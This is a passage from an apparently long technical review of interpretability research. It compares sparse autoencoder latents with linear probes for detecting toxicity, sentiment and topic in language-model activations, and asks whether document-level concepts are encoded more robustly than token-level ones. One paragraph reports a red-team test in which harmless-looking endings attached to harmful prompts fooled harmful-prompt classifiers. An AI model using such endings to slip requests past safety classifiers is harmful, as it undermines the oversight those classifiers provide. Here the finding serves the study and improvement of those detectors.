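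The Llama results are harder to interpret. Ablating the shared features raised the toxicity score instead of lowering it. For sentiment, ablating the probe-only features moved the score from −0.47 to 2.40, far beyond zero. The truthfulness probe was only 55 percent accurate, so it hardly measured truthfulness.

The paper also claims that the four concepts have nearly perpendicular directions in the model, with cosine similarities of at most 0.069 in absolute value. But the researchers had applied Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, which makes directions perpendicular by subtracting from each one its overlap with those before it. Two directions 60 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.5, would become perpendicular. Only the similarities before this step could show how the model arranges the concepts. The appendix somewhat confusingly describes the directions used for tracing as raw differences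 between averages.

### Did the paired texts remove the keywords?

ParaDetox pairs each toxic sentence with a polite rewrite on the same topic, so a probe cannot use the topic to tell them apart. Palit and colleagues argue that this isolates the intent to harm. But the difference between the two sentences is usually the offensive words, so pairing may make those words an even clearer cue.

The paper's analysis supports this. Two features in the first layer, each present in about half of the prompts, best predicted the toxicity score. One fired on insults about people's intelligence or sanity, and the other on swear words and slurs. When either fired, the predicted score rose by more than 17 points. First-layer features can't depend on much context, so they are unlikely to distinguish an insult from a quotation of it.

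These interpretations also need caution. The supposed swear-word feature can't respond only to swearing, because it appeared in 87 of 100 film reviews in the sentiment analysis. It was the strongest predictor there and fired about equally on positive and negative reviews. Palit and colleagues describe it there as a sign of the film-review style.

The reasoning and truthfulness probes had similar problems. One prominent reasoning feature fired on comparisons such as "formal or casual", which are more common in the multi-step questions, and one truthfulness feature fired on the names of cities and countries. The shape of the traced network predicted which layers would have accurate probes (rank correlation of 0.91 in Gemma), although in Llama the evidence for this was much weaker once the researchers removed differences between concepts. The correlation also doesn't show that an accurate probe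 detects the intended concept.

These results don't settle whether the models use a representation of toxicity. The probe-only features show that much of the score can disappear without affecting the most likely next token, but the next token often doesn't depend on whether the text is toxic. Removing the sentiment direction was a stronger test because the model then had to judge reviews. The equivalent for toxicity would be to ask a model whether a speaker is attacking someone or quoting an attack, remove the probe's direction, and compare the damage with that from removing only the features for swear words.

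## Do sparse autoencoder features make better probes?

Probes on SAE latents are usually no more accurate than ordinary linear probes on the same activations, even when training data is scarce or badly labelled. Their main advantage is that researchers can look up what each latent responds to, which has helped them find flaws in some training sets. But the descriptions of latents are sometimes wrong, and researchers have often found the same flaws with ordinary probes.

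### The case for latents

The argument for SAEs is based on the weaknesses of neurons and probes. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) argues that neurons and residual-stream coordinates often don't represent single concepts. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) adds that supervised methods, which include probes, only find what the researcher already thought to look for. An SAE learns its directions without labels, so it might find one for insults or film criticism without anyone looking for it.

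If latents match human concepts, a probe should need only a few of them. It should also learn from fewer examples, because it has few weights to fit, and a person should be able to see what it relies on.

An SAE computes latent j from an activation h as

z_j = f(w_j·h + b_j),

where w_j and b_j are fixed once the SAE is trained, and f sets most values to zero. One common version of f zeroes negative values, another zeroes everything below a learned threshold, and a third keeps only the largest values. To build an SAE probe, the researcher runs the frozen SAE on the training activations, selects k latents by mean difference, just as for neurons, and fits a logistic regression to them.

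The SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they can't contain information that the activation lacks. They usually contain less, because the reconstruction is imperfect. An SAE probe can therefore beat an ordinary linear probe in only two ways. Restricting the probe to meaningful inputs may stop it from fitting chance patterns in a small training set, and the nonlinear function f may help.

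Sparse autoencoder features could help when a probe averages over tokens. Suppose a 200-token comment has ten abusive tokens whose projection onto an "abuse" direction is 4, while the projections of the other 190 tokens fluctuate between −1 and 1. A latent that keeps projections above 2 and sets the rest to zero averages 0.2 over this comment and 0 over a harmless one. An ordinary mean-pooled probe also averages the fluctuations, which can hide a difference this small.

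### Favourable results and their baselines

Bricken, Marcus and colleagues described early experiments at Anthropic on detecting harmful prompts about biological weapons in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024). They trained classifiers on synthetic prompts and tested them on other synthetic sets and on prompts written by people. When they took each latent's maximum value across the prompt, SAE probes matched or slightly outperformed raw-activation probes on the synthetic sets. On the human-written prompts, the raw-activation probes did slightly better in Claude 3 Sonnet.

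The largest advantage for latents was on synthetic prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or converted to base64, which encodes text as a string of letters, digits and symbols. On these prompts, the SAE probe had an AUC of 0.96 and the ordinary probe 0.90. The gap may partly reflect the extra biology text in the SAE's training data and the use of maximum pooling, which suits latents better than raw activations. Bricken and colleagues suggested that attention-weighted pooling might improve both kinds of probe, but didn't test it.

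One of their results makes even a good SAE score hard to interpret. They trained a classifier only on the SAE's error, the part of the activation that the latents fail to reconstruct, and it did about as well as classifiers trained on the latents or the full activations. They suggest that SAE training shrinks the latents' values and leaves a little of every feature in the error. Whatever the reason, the latents didn't capture all the information about harmfulness.

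The results for toxicity are even closer. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* compared latents with the model's own activations on multilingual toxicity data. These are its F1 scores for Gemma-2-9B, averaged over the classes.

| Input to the classifier | Layer 9 | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 0.759 | 0.794 | 0.766 |
| Ordinary activations | 0.772 | 0.792 | 0.765 |

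The latents lead by at most 0.002, while the ordinary activations lead by 0.013 at layer 9. Keeping only the 10 to 50 latents with the largest mean differences sometimes did as well as using all of them, which gives the original argument more support. The paper concluded that SAE features did better overall on its safety-related datasets, but Kantamneni and colleagues object that it pooled latents across many tokens while its baseline probes used only one token.

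*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) includes sparse probing as one of eight tests for comparing SAEs. The sparse probing test has 35 yes-or-no tasks, nearly all about whole passages. They cover the language of parliamentary speeches, the programming language of source files, the topic of AG News articles, the category and sentiment of Amazon reviews, and the profession of the person described in a short biography. The researchers cut every text to 128 tokens, averaged each latent over the tokens, and used 4,000 training and 1,000 test texts per task.

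Every SAE tested did much better than a probe on k coordinates of the residual stream, which was 65 percent accurate at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. That baseline is easy to beat because the coordinates aren't a privileged basis. The test was designed to compare SAEs with one another, and it doesn't show that latents beat a probe on the whole activation.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the same tasks on a widely used SAE with about 65,000 latents, trained on the same layer. Average accuracy was 72.2 percent with a single latent and 85.2 percent with five. So one latent rarely captures a whole property of this kind, though a few together do fairly well.

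Karvonen and colleagues also report that a probe on the full residual stream was 94 percent accurate in Pythia-1B and 84 percent accurate in a copy with random weights. Five latents from a trained model did about as well as a dense probe on an untrained one, though the comparison is rough because the models differ.

### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether someone who already has good ordinary probes gains anything by adding SAE probes. They used 113 yes-or-no datasets on topics including facts about historical figures, grammar, news topics and hate speech. Most of their experiments used the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, where ordinary probes did best.

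They compared SAE probes, which used 16 or 128 latents from SAEs of three sizes, with five baseline methods. Logistic regression, the usual linear probe, was the baseline that most often had the highest score. Another baseline reduced the activations to a few main directions before fitting a regression. The others were nearest neighbours (which copies the labels of the most similar training texts), XGBoost (which combines many small decision trees) and a small neural network.

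For each dataset, they chose the method with the highest validation AUC and recorded its test AUC, first with only the baselines available and then with the SAE probes added. Suppose the best baseline has an AUC of 0.90 on validation texts and 0.89 on test texts, while an SAE probe has 0.91 and 0.87. Once the SAE probe is added, the researcher would choose it, and the test AUC would fall by 0.02. This is a fairer test than comparing the best test scores, which would favor the group with more probes.

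With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. This is unsurprising, since good inputs matter less when data is plentiful. The researchers then tried four harder conditions.

| Condition | What changed | How they compared the probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | Between 2 and 1,024 training examples | Choice by validation AUC |
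| Class imbalance | Positives from 5 to 95 percent of the texts | Choice by validation AUC |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression |
| Changed inputs | Test texts unlike the training texts, in 8 datasets | One SAE probe against logistic regression |

In the last two conditions, the probes were fixed in advance because validation scores would have been misleading. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance in any condition, and they often did worse than logistic regression on changed inputs.

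The result for scarce data is the strongest evidence against latents, because having fewer weights to fit should help most when there are few examples. Tie-breaking makes this result slightly less clear. With a handful of examples, many methods had perfect validation scores, and the researchers broke ties in favour of the SAE probes, so they often chose an SAE probe that had not scored better than the alternatives. Even so, if latents were much better inputs for small datasets, choosing them so often should have raised the average.

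They repeated the tests, except those with changed inputs, on Llama-3.1-8B using SAEs from a different research group. SAE probes again had no overall advantage, although they did well on a few datasets.

### Why pooling made SAE probes look better

Bricken and colleagues had pooled their latents across tokens, so Kantamneni and colleagues also tested pooling on a random sample of their own datasets. When both kinds of probe used only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2 percent of the datasets. Using each latent's maximum across the text raised this to 19.6 percent, but the ordinary probes still used only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues then added attention-weighted pooling for the ordinary probes and used validation scores to choose between the pooled and last-token versions of both kinds of probe. With this change, SAE probes won on 8.7 percent.

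More than half of the apparent advantage of pooled latents therefore came from the pooling. The exact percentages are uncertain, though, because the paper describes a sample of 60 datasets but its table of scores lists 46. The three percentages match 1, 9 and 4 datasets out of 46. It is clear that SAE probes rarely won, but the drop from 19.6 to 8.7 percent is a difference of five datasets.

### The topic, sentiment and toxicity datasets

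About a fifth of the 113 datasets concern the topic, sentiment or toxicity of a passage. They cover film reviews, Amazon reviews, emotions in tweets, toxic comments, hate speech, and the subjects of news articles, medical texts and IT support requests. Kantamneni and colleagues didn't average these separately but published AUC scores for some of them.

| Dataset | Ordinary probe, last token | Best of six SAE probes | Ordinary probe, attention-weighted |
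|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.722 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
| Tweets expressing happiness | 0.787 | 0.853 | 0.851 |
| Tweets expressing sadness | 0.710 | 0.746 | 0.777 |
| Political news | 0.978 | 0.973 | 0.965 |
| Entertainment news | 0.951 | 0.973 | 0.965 |
| Medical texts on digestive disease | 0.618 | 0.686 | 0.655 |

For hate speech and the two emotions, the best SAE probe clearly beats an ordinary probe on the last token, but attention-weighted pooling closes the gap or reverses it, which matches the overall pattern. SAE latents lead by 0.008 on entertainment news and 0.031 on digestive disease. But the SAE column shows the highest of six test scores, which gives it an unfair advantage over the single scores in the columns on either side. The two AG News topics in the published table don't distinguish the methods because every score rounds to 1.000, and text length probably explains much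 of that.

The published scores leave out the film reviews and toxic comments. *Classifying representations of sparse autoencoders (SAEs)*, an informal test posted on a forum, trained logistic regressions to separate positive from negative reviews, using either SAE latents or the original activations from two small Pythia models. The latents did consistently worse. The SAEs were an early attempt and the author suspected a mistake in the code, so the result is weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with the larger study.

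### A latent that only knew English

Three of the eight datasets with changed inputs involved detecting a phrase in English sentences, with translated sentences as the test set. A single latent identified one of these phrases, "living room", with an AUC of 0.99 in English, and the latent's automatically generated description mentioned living rooms and parlours in houses or apartments. Its AUC fell to 0.64 on French sentences. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English version and did not activate on the French one.

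Nothing in the latent's description suggested that it depended on English. The researchers also asked o1, an OpenAI model, to rank the probe's eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were. It ranked the living-room latent first and a latent for laboratory equipment last, but the laboratory latent did slightly better on the French sentences, with an AUC of 0.65. Using only the top-ranked latent instead of all eight raised the probe's AUC on changed inputs by 0.024 for this task and 0.052 for another, but didn't help on a third. These gains were much smaller than the losses from the change in inputs.

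This seems to contradict Bricken and colleagues, whose SAE probe generalized better to translated text than the ordinary probe did, but the tasks were very different. "Living room" is a token-level concept, and translation replaces the tokens that define it, whereas a harmful request keeps its subject and purpose. A pooled probe can combine many latents, some of which may work in several languages. *Qwen-Scope* also found that toxicity latents selected on English texts worked well in French and Russian. None of the eight datasets with changed inputs was about topic, sentiment or toxicity. The failure on "living room" is therefore a reason to test SAE probes in other languages, but it isn't evidence that toxicity latents will fail there.

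The other cautionary case is the dataset of human and ChatGPT writing, in which the final punctuation revealed who wrote the text. The best latent's description, which mentioned statistical data and measurements, didn't help expose this. The researchers found the problem by looking at where the latent fired and then counting the last tokens in each class. They first noticed the flaw through latents, but the ordinary probe also responded most strongly to punctuation, so inspecting it would have revealed the flaw too.

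### Newer designs and better selection

If the SAEs were limiting the probes, better SAEs should make better probes. One known problem with SAEs is absorption, which results from training them to use as few latents as possible. Suppose an SAE has one latent for sport and another for football. Activating both on every football article is redundant, so training may produce a latent for "sport except football" instead of the general sport latent. A one-latent probe for sport would then miss the football articles. Karvonen and colleagues give a real example, a latent for words starting with S that can fire on 95 percent of such words and miss an arbitrary 5 percent.

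Matryoshka SAEs, a design from late 2024, learn broad and narrow features at the same time to avoid this. In SAEBench, they did best on sparse probing when about 40 to 200 latents were active per token. When more than 200 were active, the original SAE design did best for probes using one latent, but all the designs scored similarly. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) found that a short extra round of training substantially improved the sparse-probing scores of SAEs with the original design, though results on SAEBench as a whole were mixed.

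Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer ones did slightly better, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

Small gains are hard to detect with these tests. Chanin ran the SAEBench tasks five times on the same SAE with different random seeds, and found that two single runs with k = 1 must differ by about 3.5 percentage points for the gap to be convincing. A gap of 0.4 points is enough in the 113-dataset version, which was the most reliable of the tests he examined. But even that version did not reliably separate SAEs that differed in only one setting. Claims that a particular design makes better probes therefore need evidence from several training runs and many datasets.

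Changing how the probe uses its latents has helped a little. Kantamneni and colleagues found that probes improved with larger k and with SAEs that had more latents active per token, while the total number of latents hardly mattered. These improvements fit poorly with the original argument, because both changes move the probe further from using a few clean concepts. They also tried replacing each pooled latent with a 1 if it exceeded a threshold and a 0 otherwise, as *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* had recommended, but this made the probes worse. The next section covers SAEs that separate features that change slowly across a text from those that change at every token.

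### Are neurons already sparse enough?

The case for SAEs assumed that neurons are poor units of analysis. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons used the wrong neurons. *Sparse Feature Circuits* called any coordinate of a model's activations a "neuron", whether or not a nonlinear function had just acted on it. Its comparison used the output of the feed-forward layer, after the second matrix has mixed the neurons together, and those coordinates have no privileged meaning.

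Arora and colleagues looked for circuits for subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B, such as preferring "are" to "is" after "The parents". A circuit is a small set of units that is enough to produce a particular behaviour. They scored each unit's contribution, left the highest-scoring units unchanged and fixed all the others at their average values. A good circuit preserves the model's preference for the right verb, and fixing the circuit's own units instead should remove that preference.

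Circuits built from the neurons just after the nonlinearity were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the feed-forward outputs, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE latents. With a better method of scoring contributions, about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, as efficiently as the SAE latents. Neurons also leave no reconstruction error, because they are part of the model.

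The result concerns how many units a model needs to choose a verb, not how well a probe detects a review's sentiment, but it does suggest a better baseline for sparse probing. Karvonen and colleagues compared k latents with k coordinates of the residual stream, which have the same weakness as the feed-forward outputs. A fairer comparison would use k neurons of the kind that Gurnee and colleagues used to identify French and computer code. The scores Gurnee and colleagues reported aren't comparable with SAEBench's, because the models, tasks and metrics all differ, so whether latents beat neurons on topic, sentiment or toxicity is still an open question.

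### Readability without extra accuracy

A researcher might accept a slightly less accurate probe to know what it detects. SAEBench tests how well latents can be described by having one language model describe a latent from texts that activate it, and another use the description to predict which new texts will activate it. Latents scored significantly higher than neurons and than coordinates of the residual stream. So even if neurons give equally small circuits, latents may be easier to describe.

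Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE probe that relied partly on a latent for instructions about academic formatting, such as word limits and italics, as a sign that a prompt was harmless. That pattern held in the training data but is obviously a bad rule. They wrote three harmless-looking endings that activate the latent and attached each to 300 harmful prompts. The SAE probe classified almost all of the 900 resulting prompts as harmless, and the attack also worked on the ordinary probe. They looked for a similar weakness using the coordinates with the largest weights in the ordinary probe, from which they derived endings like "Thanks so much for your help!". Those endings did not fool either probe very often.

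Both probes had the same flaw, but the latents made it much easier to find. Removing the latent and retraining lowered the probe's scores on most of the test sets, presumably because those sets had the same pattern.

A latent's description needs checking against the texts that activate it. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, although its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". The latent that separated AG News topics was described as relating to mathematical and programming notation. Other descriptions were more helpful. The best latent for fake news responded to conspiracy theories and secretive organisations, which explains how a probe could reach an AUC of 0.968 without any fact-checking.

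Even a latent with an accurate description may hold only part of a concept. SAEBench tests this by training a probe on data in which two properties always occur together. For example, all the book reviews might be positive and all the music reviews negative, so a probe meant to detect the product also learns sentiment. Ablating the latents for sentiment should help the probe identify the product. The score is the share of the lost accuracy that ablation restores. In Chanin's runs, which combined Amazon reviews with biographies in which gender and profession were linked, ablating 10 latents restored 17 percent and ablating 500 restored 35 percent. Chanin advises against using this test to rank SAEs, because some scores get worse as an SAE trains. Still, if 10 latents held nearly everything the probe had learned about sentiment or gender, ablating them should have restored far more than 17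 percent.

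## Are document-level concepts encoded more robustly than token-level ones?

Current evidence doesn't show that document-level concepts are more robust in general. Their clearest advantage is that every token in a document has the same label, so a probe can average over many tokens. Single-token probes can't do this, and on BERT they were right about part of speech far more often than about topic. BERT carries topic mostly in components that change slowly along a text, but a slow signal can still be weak, and a probe that uses it can fail on a new kind of text.

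### Four meanings of "robust"

| Sense | Test |
|---|---|
| Easy to learn | How many labelled examples does a probe need to reach a given score? |
| Widespread | At how many layers and token positions does a probe score well? |
| Resistant to damage | How much does the score fall after adding noise, or ablating neurons, directions or positions? |
| Stable | How much does the score fall on new domains, wordings and text lengths? |

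A concept can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, if a model stored a review's sentiment only at the final full stop, a last-token probe might learn to detect it from a few examples, but ablating that position would erase it.

The test for widespread encoding favours document-level concepts by definition. In a 200-token review, a probe for the verdict can use any token, because they all have the same label. A probe for whether "dull" is an adjective has one obvious token to use, plus any later ones that keep the information.

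Training set sizes are hard to compare because a document has one topic label but a part-of-speech label for every token. A hundred labelled documents of 200 tokens each give a topic probe 100 independent labels and a part-of-speech probe 20,000. Matching the number of documents therefore favours the part-of-speech probe, while matching the number of labels gives the topic probe far more text.

### How much averaging can explain

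Suppose a linear probe gives each token a score. The mean score is d higher in positive documents than in negative ones, and the scores within each class have a standard deviation of 1. Any two tokens in a document also have correlated noise, with correlation r, perhaps because the author's style raises or lowers all the scores together. The average of T scores then has a variance of

(1/T²)(T + T(T − 1)r) = (1 + (T − 1)r)/T.

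Dividing d by the square root of this variance gives the gap between the classes, measured in standard deviations of the average score:

separation = d·√(T/(1 + (T − 1)r)).

If the scores follow a normal distribution, the AUC is Φ(separation/√2), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The table shows the AUC for d = 0.3.

| Tokens averaged | r = 0 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 |
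|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.68 |

If the noise is independent across tokens, averaging 100 barely informative tokens gives a nearly perfect classifier. A small correlation r removes much of this gain, because averaging can't cancel noise that all the tokens share. At r = 0.05, a document of any length provides no more information than 20 independent tokens, and the AUC never exceeds 0.83. Tokens in real documents share an author, a subject and a format, and attention mixes information between them, so r is unlikely to be zero.

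The formula also assumes that every token carries some of the signal. If only 10 tokens in a 200-token comment carry it, averaging shrinks the gap from 0.3 to 0.015, and the AUC is 0.56 even with independent noise. A probe on one of those 10 tokens would have an AUC of 0.58.

Averaging can also distort a test of resistance to damage. A document-level concept with d = 0.3 and r = 0.05, averaged over 100 tokens, has an AUC of 0.81, the same as a token-level concept with a gap of 1.23 at a single token. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 2 to every token's score lowers the AUC to 0.65 for the token-level concept but only to 0.75 for the document-level one. The document-level concept looks more robust, although its signal at each token is only about a quarter as strong.

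### One token at a time

Probing single tokens removes this advantage. Tamkin, Jurafsky and Goodman (2020), in *Language Through a Prism*, trained softmax classifiers, which are linear probes for multiple classes, on individual token activations from BERT's last layer. One classifier predicted the token's part of speech. Another predicted which of the 20 newsgroups the token's post came from, so it had to predict the topic even from the activation of a word like "the".

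The probes were 94.6 percent accurate for part of speech and 28.9 percent for topic. After further training of BERT on Wikipedia articles, accuracy rose to 95.9 percent for part of speech and 32.2 percent for topic.

The topic probe beats guessing among the 20 newsgroups, which would be right about 5 percent of the time, so a single token carries some information about the topic. But the probe closes only 29 percent of the gap between guessing and a perfect score. Even if a simple baseline scored 50 percent on part of speech, the part-of-speech probe would close 92 percent of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score.

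The comparison is somewhat unfair to topic. BERT's activation at a word contains information about the word's identity, which reveals a lot about its part of speech. In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) found that even on BERT models with random weights, single-token probes for part of speech had an F1 above 0.6, averaged over its classes. They also found that topic was easiest to read from the lower layers of fully trained models, so BERT's last layer may be a poor place to look for it.

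### Slow and fast components

Topic usually changes slowly over a text, while part of speech changes from word to word. Tamkin and colleagues used this difference to separate them. For one coordinate of BERT's activations, let x_0 to x_(N−1) be its values at the N tokens of a text. The discrete cosine transform rewrites them as a sum of waves, with weights

f_k = Σ_n x_n cos[π(n + ½)k/N].

The wave with k = 0 is constant and represents the average. Waves with larger k change faster. Setting some of the weights to zero and reversing the transform removes the corresponding waves. For example, the values 3, 1, 3, 1 average 2. Keeping only the constant wave gives 2, 2, 2, 2, and removing it leaves 1, −1, 1, −1.

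Tamkin and colleagues divided the waves into five bands and probed each one separately. Topic probes were most accurate on the slowest band, and substantially more accurate there than on the original activations. For part of speech, the fastest band was the best of the five, but the original activations gave higher accuracy. A middle band worked best for dialogue acts, which are the functions of utterances in a conversation, such as apologising or hedging.

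However, the slowest band contains only k = 0 and k = 1. By the formula above, the k = 1 wave completes half a cycle over the input, so its period is 1,024 tokens for a 512-token text (the paper gives 256). A token's filtered activation is therefore close to the document average plus a gradual drift. The improvement for topic is about as large as expected from mean pooling, so it supports the averaging explanation.

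They then built the filters into BERT. A "prism layer" divided the 768 coordinates of the last layer into five groups and limited each group to one band. They trained this model and an ordinary BERT on Wikipedia articles for another 50,000 steps. The table shows single-token accuracy in percent.

| Activations given to the probe | Topic | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 32.2 | 95.9 |
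| BERT with a prism layer | 51.0 | 94.4 |
| Only its slowest group | 45.1 | 16.8 |
| Only its fastest group | 5.3 | 84.1 |

The slowest group held most of the topic information, and the fastest held almost none. Forcing this split raised topic accuracy by 19 points and lowered part-of-speech accuracy by only 1.5. But the filter combines information from the whole text before the probe sees any token, so this is no longer a single-token test. Adding a prism layer after every layer of BERT, instead of only the last, reduced topic accuracy to 45.2 percent, possibly because it limited what the model could compute.

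### Sparse autoencoders with slow features

More recent work has looked for the same division in SAE latents. An ordinary SAE learns from each token separately. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) argue that this is why many latents detect narrow patterns, such as "The" at the start of a sentence, instead of the topic of the text.

Their SAE has about 16,000 latents. The first fifth, called high-level latents, have to reconstruct the activation as well as they can by themselves. The remaining low-level latents then fill in what is missing. An additional loss encourages the high-level latents to have similar values at neighbouring tokens. For pair i in a batch of neighbouring tokens, this loss is

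−log[exp(s(z_i, z′_i)) / Σ_j exp(s(z_i, z′_j))],

where z_i is the vector of high-level latents at one token, z′_i is the vector at the token before it, and s is cosine similarity. The full loss also includes the same term with the two tokens' roles reversed.

Suppose a batch has two pairs of neighbouring tokens, each from a different text. If a token has a similarity of 0.8 to its neighbour and 0.1 to the other text's token, the loss is 0.40. If both similarities are 0.8, the loss rises to 0.69. The loss is therefore lower when latents stay similar within a text and differ between texts than when they have the same value everywhere.

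Bhalla and colleagues measured how sharply latents changed between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the model's activation. In their SAE for Gemma-2-2B, the value was 0.10 for the high-level latents and 0.15 for the low-level ones. The values were 0.15 and 0.12 in a Matryoshka SAE, which groups its latents similarly but has no loss for neighbouring tokens. Both SAEs captured 75 percent of the variance in the activations, so the smoother latents didn't reduce reconstruction quality.

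They then trained k-sparse probes on the latents for tokens from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. The probes predicted the question's subject, which question the token came from, and the token's part of speech. The temporal SAE did much better than the other SAEs for subject and question, and about as well for part of speech.

The table shows how changes to the design affected the accuracy of five-latent probes on Pythia-160M. A value of +0.10 means accuracy was 10 percentage points higher than with the standard temporal SAE.

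| Change to the design | Subject | Which question | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with a random recent token, not the previous one | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| Make half of the latents high-level | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
| Make a tenth of the latents high-level | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Replace the contrastive loss with a simple penalty on change | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |

Comparing more distant tokens made it easier to identify the question but not its subject, so a latent that stays active throughout a text may represent that particular text rather than its topic. The high score for identifying questions is also partly due to the additional loss, which rewards almost exactly that ability.

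These experiments are better evidence about SAEs than about the model's encoding. Every SAE in the comparison used the same activations, so the information about subject was in those activations whether or not a given SAE isolated it. An SAE training loss that makes a concept easier to read from five latents doesn't make the concept more robust inside the model.

Slow latents can also stay active too long. When Bhalla and colleagues joined several unrelated texts, some latents that fired on one text kept firing in the next. They suggest that the model may retain earlier context. The loss could also contribute, since it penalises sudden changes between neighbouring tokens.

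Across 30 features, adding a high-level latent to the model's activations changed the meaning of its output over a wider range of strengths than adding latents from other SAEs. At high strengths, latents from the other SAEs often made the model repeat the same token. This suggests that the effect of high-level latents is less sensitive to the exact size of an intervention, but not that they are easier to read or harder to remove.

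### Does a lasting property help prediction more?

Models may encode document-level concepts robustly because these concepts stay useful throughout a text. Knowing that a text is about geology helps a model predict every later word, while knowing that the current word is an adjective helps mainly with the next word or two. Zhang and colleagues' de Finetti argument makes this idea more precise for topic.

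Token-level properties are also useful throughout a text. Suppose that knowing the topic saves 0.05 bits on each of 500 tokens, or 25 bits in total, and that knowing one word's part of speech saves 1 bit on the next word. Since every word has a part of speech, tracking it saves 500 bits over the whole text. Usefulness is therefore a good reason to expect topic information to persist, but a poor reason to expect it to be clearer than part of speech at any given token. The model could also use attention to recompute the topic from earlier words, without storing it at every position.

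The evidence from BERT doesn't favour the argument either. Tamkin and colleagues found that the bands most useful for BERT's task, predicting hidden words, resembled those for part of speech, not topic. When they hid 100 words in a row, so that the model had no nearby words to rely on, the prism model gave the correct words a clearly higher probability than ordinary BERT did. With ordinary training, BERT had apparently learned to rely mostly on local clues, even though more distant ones could have helped.

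GPT-style models may gain more from tracking the topic than BERT-style models do, because they can't use the words that come later. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a GPT-style model has to update its estimate of the topic after every word, whereas a BERT-style model needs only one estimate because it predicts all the hidden words from the same visible ones. In their experiments on artificial documents, topic probes did far better on the GPT-style model than on the BERT-style one when the topics were evenly mixed. This is consistent with topic being more useful to GPT-style models, although the two models also differed in architecture.

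### Which features can share neurons?

Gurnee and colleagues make a different argument, based on interference between features that share neurons. They looked for neurons that respond to 21 compound words, such as "prime factors", whose meaning differs from that of their parts. For each compound, they collected 2,000 short sequences ending in it, 4,000 ending in its first word followed by a different word, and 4,000 ending in its second word preceded by a different one. They probed only the last token.

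Many single neurons in the early layers separated the compound from the other endings almost perfectly. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons fired on many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven", which is probably the start of "International Covenant". Anyone who looked only at its 20 strongest activations would have missed most of this variety.

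Gurnee and colleagues argue that compound words can share neurons with little interference because no two of them can end at the same token, whereas context features, such as being in French or being a patent, can occur together. To see why co-occurrence matters, suppose features A and B have overlapping directions, and a later neuron is used to detect A. It subtracts 0.75 from the score along A's direction and outputs zero if the result is negative.

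| Features present | Score along A's direction | Neuron's output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only B | 0.5 | 0 |
| Only A | 1 | 0.25 |
| Both | 1.5 | 0.75 |

The threshold removes the false signal from B alone. But when both features are present, A appears three times as strong as when it is alone. This never happens if A and B are compound words, and it is very unusual if they are rare features that occur independently. If each is present at one token in 1,000, both are present at one in a million.

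Their other argument is that many context features depend on graded evidence. "Security" either follows "social" or it doesn't, so a neuron can have a sharp threshold, but a model may have to detect French from many small clues. If the evidence for French gives a score of only 0.4, a neuron that also responds to B can't distinguish it from the 0.5 produced by B alone. A separate neuron is therefore more useful for French.

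The French, Go and patent neurons fit this prediction. But the argument is about how neurons compute features, not how easily a probe can read them from the residual stream. The stream mostly stores features that earlier layers have computed, and its directions can be nearly orthogonal. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in absolute value. A dense probe could detect a compound word in the stream as easily as a language, or more easily, because the boundary between the classes is sharper.

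Having a dedicated neuron could even make a concept less robust to ablation. For most compound words, between one and five neurons stood out, but all of the best 50 in a layer had high F1 scores, so a probe could still use the others if one were ablated. Context neurons may have substitutes too, since ablating a single French neuron hardly affected the largest Pythia model. The two cases aren't directly comparable, though, because the first concerns a probe's score and the second concerns the model's predictions.

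The probe scores for compound words and context features aren't comparable, because only the context probes used averaged activations. The share of positive examples also differed, so a probe that always predicted "yes" would get an F1 of 0.33 for compound words and 0.20 for context features.

Token-level concepts were more consistent across model sizes. Small probes detected part of speech and compound words about equally well in every Pythia model, whereas some context features had a dedicated neuron only in the larger models.

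### When concepts appear during training

If document-level concepts were especially useful or easy to encode, they might also appear earlier in training. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues tested this on 290 BERT checkpoints, 58 from each of five training runs that started from different random weights and lasted 2 million steps. For each checkpoint, they trained linear probes for nine properties. The probes learned how much weight to give each layer and predicted the label from one token at a time.

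| Property | When the score levelled off | Layers with the most weight |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Within 10,000 steps | Middle |
| Topic | Within 10,000 steps | Lower |
| Grammatical relations between words | About 100,000 steps | Middle |
| Sentiment | Early growth, with another small rise after 100,000 steps | Higher |

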